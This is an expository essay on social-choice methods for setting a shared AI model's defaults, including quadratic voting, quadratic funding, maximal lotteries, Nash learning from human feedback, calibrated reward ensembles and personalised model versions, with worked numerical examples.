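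Polls in this form eventually ended because of their secrecy. Hansen wanted anonymous ballots so that colleagues couldn't pressure each other. But in KUNC's *A secret ballot system at Colorado's statehouse is quietly killing bills* (2022), Senator Kerry Donovan said her bill on wildfire investigations died because it ranked low, although the Senate had passed it unanimously. She also said that lobbyists knew when the poll was and emailed legislators just before it.

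A conservative group sued, and in January 2024 a judge ruled that the anonymous polls broke the state's open meetings law. The court called quadratic voting a useful tool and did not object to it if the process is open (Denver District Court, *Order Re*, 2024). The Colorado Sun explained that an open process meant publishing each legislator's votes.

Colorado Democrats replaced quadratic voting with an online survey. KUNC's *Colorado Democrats eliminate secrecy from bill ranking survey and reveal spending priorities* (2024) reports that legislators could pick a limited number of bills and that the public could see everyone's choices. Five bills tied for first place among the Senate's more expensive proposals, the kind of result that had led Hansen to try quadratic voting.

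### Deciding how much to spend

Voting can settle whether to do something, but a public good also raises the question of how much of it to supply. Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed quadratic funding for this purpose in 2018. People give money to a project, and a central fund tops up their gifts to reach

total funding = (sum of the square roots of the gifts)²

Suppose users can give money to improve a shared model's answers in Welsh. If 100 users give $1 each, the project receives (100 × √1)², or $10,000. If one user gives $100, it receives (√100)², or $100. Users give $100 in both cases, but the fund adds $9,900 in the first and nothing in the second.

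The top-up is meant to counter free riding. Without it, a user who gives one cent adds one cent to the project, and most of the benefit goes to other people. With it, if 100 users have given $1 each, one more cent from any of them adds about a dollar. Each user keeps giving until another dollar of funding is worth only a cent to them. At that point, another dollar is worth a dollar to the 100 users together, which is what it costs. The project therefore receives the amount that is best for the group, as long as givers ignore their own share of the subsidy's cost.

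That cost grows quickly. Gifts of $1 each from 10,000 users would entitle the project to $100 million, and gifts of $1 each from a million users to $1 trillion. Any real fund has to limit the top-up, which brings back some of the free riding.

### False accounts and traded votes

Quadratic funding favours projects with many supporters, which gives users an incentive to pretend to be many people. A user who sends $100 as 100 gifts of $1 from different accounts raises the project's funding from $100 to $10,000, and can keep the difference if they run the project. In general, dividing a gift equally among *k* accounts multiplies the funding by *k*.

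Quadratic voting is also vulnerable to false accounts. When people pay with money, ten votes cost $100 from one account but only $10 if split across ten accounts. When they pay with credits, each false account gets its own budget. Someone with ten accounts of 100 credits can cast 100 votes on one question, while an honest user who spreads 100 credits over 100 questions casts one vote on each. False accounts distort ordinary votes too, but a vote budget lets their owner concentrate votes on the questions where they have the most effect.

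Real people can get a similar advantage by trading votes. Suppose ten legislators each care about a different bill. If each spends 100 tokens on their own bill, every bill gets ten votes. If they instead agree to spend nine tokens each on every bill, every bill gets 30 votes and each legislator has ten tokens left. Legislators outside the agreement lose influence, although nobody has broken a rule.

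Secret ballots make such deals harder to enforce, because each member could spend their whole budget on their own bill. The Colorado judge had good reason to demand openness from elected representatives, who answer to voters. Chatbot users represent only themselves, so a developer could hide each user's votes from other users while checking that each account belongs to a different person.

### What a vote on a model's defaults would need

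People would have to be able to value each default on the ballot without knowing the results for the others. Voting by issues in trained models relies on the same assumption, which fails if, for instance, including a worked example leaves no room for a safety warning. Training can also make defaults interact in ways the ballot doesn't show, as OpenAI suspected the changes in its GPT-4o update had done.

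Whoever writes the questions gains some power over how people spend their votes. A company that wanted to keep an unpopular default could put an even less popular proposal next to it. Users would then spend credits on stopping the proposal and have fewer left for changing the default.

A long ballot also takes time. If users needed a minute for each of 100 defaults and valued their time at $20 an hour, voting would cost each of them about $33, or $33 million for a million users. Concentrating votes raises the expected gain from voting, but leaves it far below $33. Suppose a user has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding each question with a single vote, and the others spread their credits evenly. Putting ten votes on one default raises the user's chance of deciding it to about 1 in 100,000. If that default is worth $1,000 to them, the expected gain is one cent.

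A random panel would avoid most of this burden, and the organiser could verify its members' identities. Colorado's polls resemble such a panel more than a vote of all users, because they involved a few dozen known people whose job included reading the bills.

The evidence on vote budgets comes from spending bills, ballot proposals and laboratory games, so it doesn't show how people would use them to set a model's behaviour. Anthropic's 2023 public panel would have been a suitable place to try a vote budget. Its members could agree or disagree with a statement on accessibility for people with disabilities, but they couldn't give up influence over other statements to show that this one mattered more to them.

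## Lotteries, mixtures and personal versions

With a vote budget, users can win on the defaults they care about most, but each default is still the same for everyone. It doesn't have to be, because a shared model answers similar requests millions of times, unlike a town that can afford only one bridge and has to choose one place for it. The model could vary its answers by chance, so that users with different tastes take turns getting the answers they prefer, or it could vary them from user to user.

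### When every answer loses to another

Chance is most useful when majorities contradict each other. Suppose 300 users form three equal groups, which rank three answers differently:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 users | A | B | C |
| 100 users | B | C | A |
| 100 users | C | A | B |

Suppose 200 users rank three answers A, B, C, another 200 rank them B, C, A, and another 200 rank them C, A, B. Whichever answer the developer picks, two-thirds of users would prefer one particular alternative. Social choice theorists call this a Condorcet cycle, after the 18th-century mathematician who described it. All three answers have the same Borda score, so standard preference training does not favour any of them. The answer the model gives then depends on small accidents in the data or the training.

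A maximal lottery avoids this arbitrary choice. Call the share of users who prefer one answer to another, minus the share who prefer the reverse, the first answer's margin over the second. A maximal lottery gives each answer a probability, such that the lottery's average margin over every possible answer is at least zero. In the cycle, every answer beats one rival by a margin of 1/3 and loses to the other by 1/3. If the lottery picks A, B and C with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*, then

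average margin over A = (*c* − *b*)/3

average margin over B = (*a* − *c*)/3

average margin over C = (*b* − *a*)/3

None of these can be negative, so *c* is at least *b*, *a* is at least *c*, and *b* is at least *a*. All three must be equal, so the model gives each answer a third of the time.

If the groups contain 40%, 35% and 25% of users instead, the lottery gives A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. In a cycle of three answers, the probability of each is proportional to the margin between the other two. C therefore appears more often than B, although fewer users rank it first.

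The lottery is still a common outcome because everyone faces the same probabilities, but it lets each group get its first choice some of the time. Suppose the groups are equal in size and users value their first choice at 1, their second at 0.5 and their last at 0. The lottery then gives every user an average of 0.5 over many conversations. Always answering A gives the same average across all users, but one group gets 1 and another gets 0.

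*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) quotes the voting theorists Felsenthal and Machover, who thought the public might need persuading to accept so much reliance on chance. Chance is less strange in a language model, which usually draws its words at random. But a lottery suits matters of style better than limits on dangerous help. If a model refuses a request two-thirds of the time, a user who asks five times has an 87% chance of getting at least one answer.

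### Nash learning as a game between two models

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) introduced a training method that leads to such lotteries by treating training as a game. Two models answer the same prompt, and each model's payoff is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers its answer. The method aims for a Nash equilibrium, where neither model can do better by changing how it answers. Because the game is symmetrical, a model in equilibrium wins at least half of its comparisons with any opponent. In the cycle, a model that always answers A wins only a third of the time against one that always answers C, while a model that gives each answer a third of the time wins exactly half against any opponent.

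The model can train against versions of itself, so the developer doesn't need a rival's model. In the paper's main algorithm, the opponent is a blend of the current model and the initial one. As in standard RLHF, a penalty keeps the trained model close to the initial model.

In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) proved that without the penalty, the equilibrium is the maximal lottery. The margin is twice the chance of winning, minus one, so the model with the best worst-case chance of winning also has the best worst-case margin. The result still holds when people are indifferent between two answers, provided they choose at random.

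They tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They trained copies of it on 2,048 comparisons from simulated voters, then asked the copies for their favourite colour. When the voters' preferences formed a cycle, standard RLHF produced a model that always answered green, while a self-play method produced one that gave each colour about a third of the time.

In another test, three of every five voters ranked blue over red over green, and the other two ranked red over green over blue. RLHF selected red, the Borda winner, while self-play selected blue, the majority's first choice. When the researchers removed green from the options, RLHF switched to blue. The comparison somewhat favoured self-play because it used the exact vote shares in the data, whereas RLHF learned a reward model from them.

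A real prompt has countless possible answers, and a majority is unlikely to prefer one wording to every other. Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest looking for a Smith set, the smallest group of answers in which each one beats every answer outside the group. For a request to summarise the French Revolution, this might be a collection of good summaries. Halpern and colleagues note in their 2026 survey that adding an exact copy of an answer doesn't disturb a maximal lottery, but adding a very slightly different version can.

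### Why the possible loss is limited

Gölz and colleagues give a short proof that Nash learning reaches the lower limit on distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value achieved. If values again run from 0 to 1 and *β* is about 4.6, users choose a response worth 1 over one worth 0 in 99% of cases.

1. In equilibrium, the trained model wins at least half of its comparisons with any permitted model, including the one with the highest average value.
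2. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a user's chance of choosing *x* over *y* is at most 0.5 + 1.15 × (value of *x*) − 0.49 × (value of *y*). Here 1.15 is *β*/4, and 0.49 is the amount by which 99% exceeds one half.
3. Averaging this over users and responses gives 0 ≤ 1.15 × (trained model's average value) − 0.49 × (best average value).
4. The trained model therefore achieves at least 0.49/1.15, or 43%, of the best average value, which is a distortion of about 2.3.

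The corresponding proof for standard RLHF without the penalty uses the inequality in step 2 twice, so its bound is the square of this one. The guarantee for Nash learning holds for any starting model, any strength of penalty and any choice of pairs, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing.

### A bare majority can still take everything

When one answer beats every other, a maximal lottery always chooses it. In the earlier example, 51 users ranked A over B over C and 49 ranked B over C over A. A beats both rivals by 51 to 49, so any lottery that sometimes chose B or C would lose to A on average. The 49 users therefore get their last choice in every conversation. If two of A's supporters switched to the other ranking, B would win every time.

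This can be a poor result. If A's supporters value B at 0.9, switching to B would raise the average value from 0.51 to about 0.95. When people always choose the response they prefer, their choices don't show how strongly they prefer it, so the lottery still gives A. Less consistent choices can change the result. At a *β* of 4.6, A's supporters would choose A over B only 61% of the time, B would win 68% of all comparisons between the two, and the lottery would give B. The distortion guarantee depends on people choosing inconsistently in this way.

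### Lying to a lottery

Maximal lotteries aren't strategyproof. In the cycle of 300 users, if one user who prefers A to B to C reports preferring B to A to C, A's lead over B falls from 100 users to 98. Because A's lead is smaller, the lottery gives less probability to C, which beats A. C's probability falls from 33.3% to 32.9%, while A and B each rise by about 0.2 percentage points. The user gains by demoting their favourite, however much they value B, because their last choice becomes less likely and both of the others become more likely. With a million users, the same false report would reduce C's probability by about 0.0001 percentage points.

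Other rules that respect majorities in this way have the same problem. Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2022) explain in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* that, by Gibbard's work, a rule can't be strategyproof if it always picks the answer that beats all others when there is one, even if it uses chance when there isn't. The only strategyproof rules that never choose an answer when everyone prefers some other one are random dictatorships, which follow the report of a randomly drawn person. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (2022) reports that someone can manipulate a maximal lottery in most cases where no answer beats or ties with all the others.

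Cycles cause most of the difficulty. According to *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (2023), choosing the answer that beats all others is strategyproof if the number of voters is odd and such an answer exists whatever people report. Someone who prefers Y to the winner X has already ranked Y above X, so lying cannot help Y beat X.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a compromise that represents groups in proportion to their size. If a group cares only about how often the model gives its favourite answer, it does best to name that favourite honestly. It may still gain by misreporting the rest of its ranking, but the method limits that gain.

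### Mixtures that preserve disagreement

A developer can also train several reward models that disagree. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with an ensemble, a small set of reward models that each have a weight. The ensemble should be pairwise calibrated, which means that if 70% of annotators prefer one response to another, reward models with 70% of the total weight should score it higher. The calibration error is the average squared difference between these two shares.

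In the cycle, three equally weighted reward models, one for each group, together have zero error. No single ranking can match this, because a ranking such as A over B over C implies that everyone prefers A to C, when only a third of users do. The average error of that ranking is 0.22.

The method needs the share of annotators who prefer each response, but not their names or groups. This protects privacy, but different populations can produce the same shares. Suppose half of annotators prefer long answers and half short, half prefer formal answers and half casual, and no comparison varies both length and formality. One reward model for long, formal answers and another for short, casual ones would fit the data. A pair for long, casual answers and short, formal ones would fit equally well. The ensemble may therefore contain combinations of views that no annotator holds.

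The number of reward models needed depends on the accuracy the developer wants, not on the number of annotators. The reason is the same as for an opinion poll. Copying the preferences of 25 randomly chosen annotators would give an expected error of at most 0.01, equivalent to missing the true share by ten percentage points. Finding a perfect ensemble is computationally intractable in general, so Halpern and colleagues build an approximate one in stages:

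1. Train a reward model on the shares of annotators who preferred each response, instead of on majority labels.
2. Measure how far the ensemble's prediction is from the true share for each pair.
3. Train another reward model to correct these errors.
4. Adjust all the weights, and repeat from step 2.

They tested this on four datasets, with up to eight reward models based on Llama-3-8B. Ensembles of two to four had a lower error than any single fixed ranking could achieve, and the improvement levelled off at about six. But a single Bradley–Terry model can also predict a 70% share, so beating a fixed ranking is a fairly low standard. The researchers also had the reward models rank ready-made responses and found that the rankings differed, but they did not train a language model on each reward model.

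An ensemble could include a reward model that reflects extreme views. Halpern and colleagues proved a limit on how much accuracy a developer loses by removing such outliers, but the limit is loose. Suppose the ensemble's error is 0.01, and even the most typical reward model disagrees with a random annotator on 10% of pairs. Under the theorem, the developer can then remove models that disagree on more than 90% of pairs, but the error could rise to 0.19. The developer would also have to decide whose views are too unusual to represent.

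The developer can use the finished ensemble to show several answers side by side or merge them into one, to pick the model that fits a user's stated preference, or to draw a model at random for each request. The table applies these methods to the 51/49 example, with a first choice worth 1, a second choice 0.5 and a last choice 0:

| Method | Answer given | Value to the 51 users | Value to the 49 users | Average value |
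|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preference training | B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Maximal lottery | A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Random draw from a calibrated ensemble | A 51%, B 49% | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Personal versions | Each user's first choice | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

### Versions for groups and individuals

Personal versions do best in the table because the two sides no longer have to share an answer. A developer still has to find out what each user wants. Brodkey and colleagues point out that chatbots with user accounts can draw on custom instructions, settings and memory. They developed a method that uses this information to adapt one model to many groups.

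Training a separate model for each group doesn't work well when groups overlap. A young doctor who writes in Welsh, for example, belongs to three groups but gets only one answer. Treating every combination as its own group soon leaves too little data for each, since 20 groups can form more than a million combinations. The method instead keeps a lottery over responses for each group, blends the lotteries of all the groups a user belongs to, and updates them from that user's single comparison.

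With enough data, every group gets the same distortion guarantee that Nash learning gives the population as a whole, but a group with 1% of users needs about ten times as many comparisons in total as one with 10%. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. Grouping can't help if the information about users is unrelated to their preferences.

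The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes methods that adapt to individuals by learning a few reward components from everyone and a set of weights for each user. Suppose the components are brevity and detail, and response P scores 0.9 for brevity and 0.2 for detail, while response Q scores 0.3 and 0.8. For a user with weights of 0.7 for brevity and 0.3 for detail, P is worth 0.69 and Q 0.45. For a user with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, P is worth 0.34 and Q 0.70. A handful of comparisons can be enough to estimate a user's weights, but would reveal very little about the user if the developer had to start from nothing.

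Users can also state what they want. By early 2026, ChatGPT had controls for how warm or enthusiastic it sounded. OpenAI developed these controls partly in response to the GPT-4o campaigns. Instructions are less reliable for points of view than for tone. Halpern and colleagues cite evidence that models told to adopt a perspective often give inconsistent or stereotyped answers.

A personal setting removes most of the incentive problem. Each user alone decides their own version, so a false report only gives them a version they like less. Taking part also becomes worthwhile. If choosing a setting takes a minute and users value their time at $20 an hour, choosing is worth the effort when the better version is worth more than 33 cents to them. With a one-in-a-million chance of deciding a common default, the same minute would be worth it only if the default were worth more than $330,000 to the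 user. There is also no free riding, because the person who makes the effort gets the whole benefit.

Users may again gain by exaggerating wherever the developer pools their reports. If 1,000 users share a group's version, for example, each has about a thousandth of the influence over it. All users also share the same reward components, so a user who wants dry humour can't get it by adjusting weights if none of the components measures humour.

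### What remains indivisible

Some effects of a personal version fall on other people. In the earlier example of agreement, each user gained 1 when the model agreed with them and lost 3 because it agreed with everyone else. If the company gives every user a switch for this, each user turns it on, because they gain 1 and everybody else's switch stays the same. Everyone ends up 2 worse off than under a common rule against flattery, even though they all chose honestly and had full control over their own version. A model that writes political messages or angry emails also affects the people who receive them, and they have no say in the sender's settings.

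Refusals and safety limits have to be shared across users for a related reason. If one user in a million wants help with a weapon, a limit that users can switch off won't stop that person, even if everyone else leaves it on. A developer might allow a verified laboratory more than an anonymous account, but the user a limit is meant to restrain can't be the one who decides whether the limit applies.

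Users also still share the base model, because few could pay for their own. Suppose it costs $100 million to train. Split among a million users, that is $100 each, but 1,000 users who wanted a different base model would have to pay $100,000 each. The choice of training data and languages therefore affects everyone who uses a version of the shared model.

A common starting point also limits how much the versions can differ. Brodkey and colleagues require every version to stay within a fixed distance of one reference model, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose the maximum distance is 1, and the reference model gives a certain answer 1% of the time. Even if everyone in a group wants that answer, their version can give it only about 36% of the time.

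### How far personalisation should go

Halpern and colleagues keep their ensembles small, partly because they worry that extreme personalisation could reinforce people's biases, create echo chambers and increase polarisation. The 2026 survey adds that such personalisation could narrow the information people see, and reports calls to limit it. For instance, a user who distrusts vaccines might end up with a model that has learned to express the same distrust. This would also be a problem for other people, whose health partly depends on that user's decisions.

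But the versions' responses matter more than their number. A user with only four to choose from can still pick the one that always agrees with them. Halpern and colleagues' experiments didn't measure whether personal versions create echo chambers, so the size of the risk is uncertain.

Defenders of personalisation can reply that giving everyone the same answer isn't neutral either. Halpern and colleagues accept that apparently neutral responses can hide a slant. They consider a neutral answer or a refusal often safer on highly contested questions, but warn that refusing too often makes a model less useful. They want models to adapt to people's circumstances, cultures and values where appropriate. Adults choose their own newspapers and friends, and it is hard to see why a company should stop them choosing a blunt or cheerful chatbot. The case for limiting personalisation is much stronger for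 factual claims and for conduct that affects others than for tone or length.

Any bound is a common default that someone has to set. Suppose a formality setting runs from 0 to 10, the developer allows only 2 to 8, and 95% of users have an ideal setting within that range. Those users have little personal reason to vote on the bounds, since their own version would stay the same. If the developer let volunteers decide, it would hear mainly from the 5% who want a wider range.
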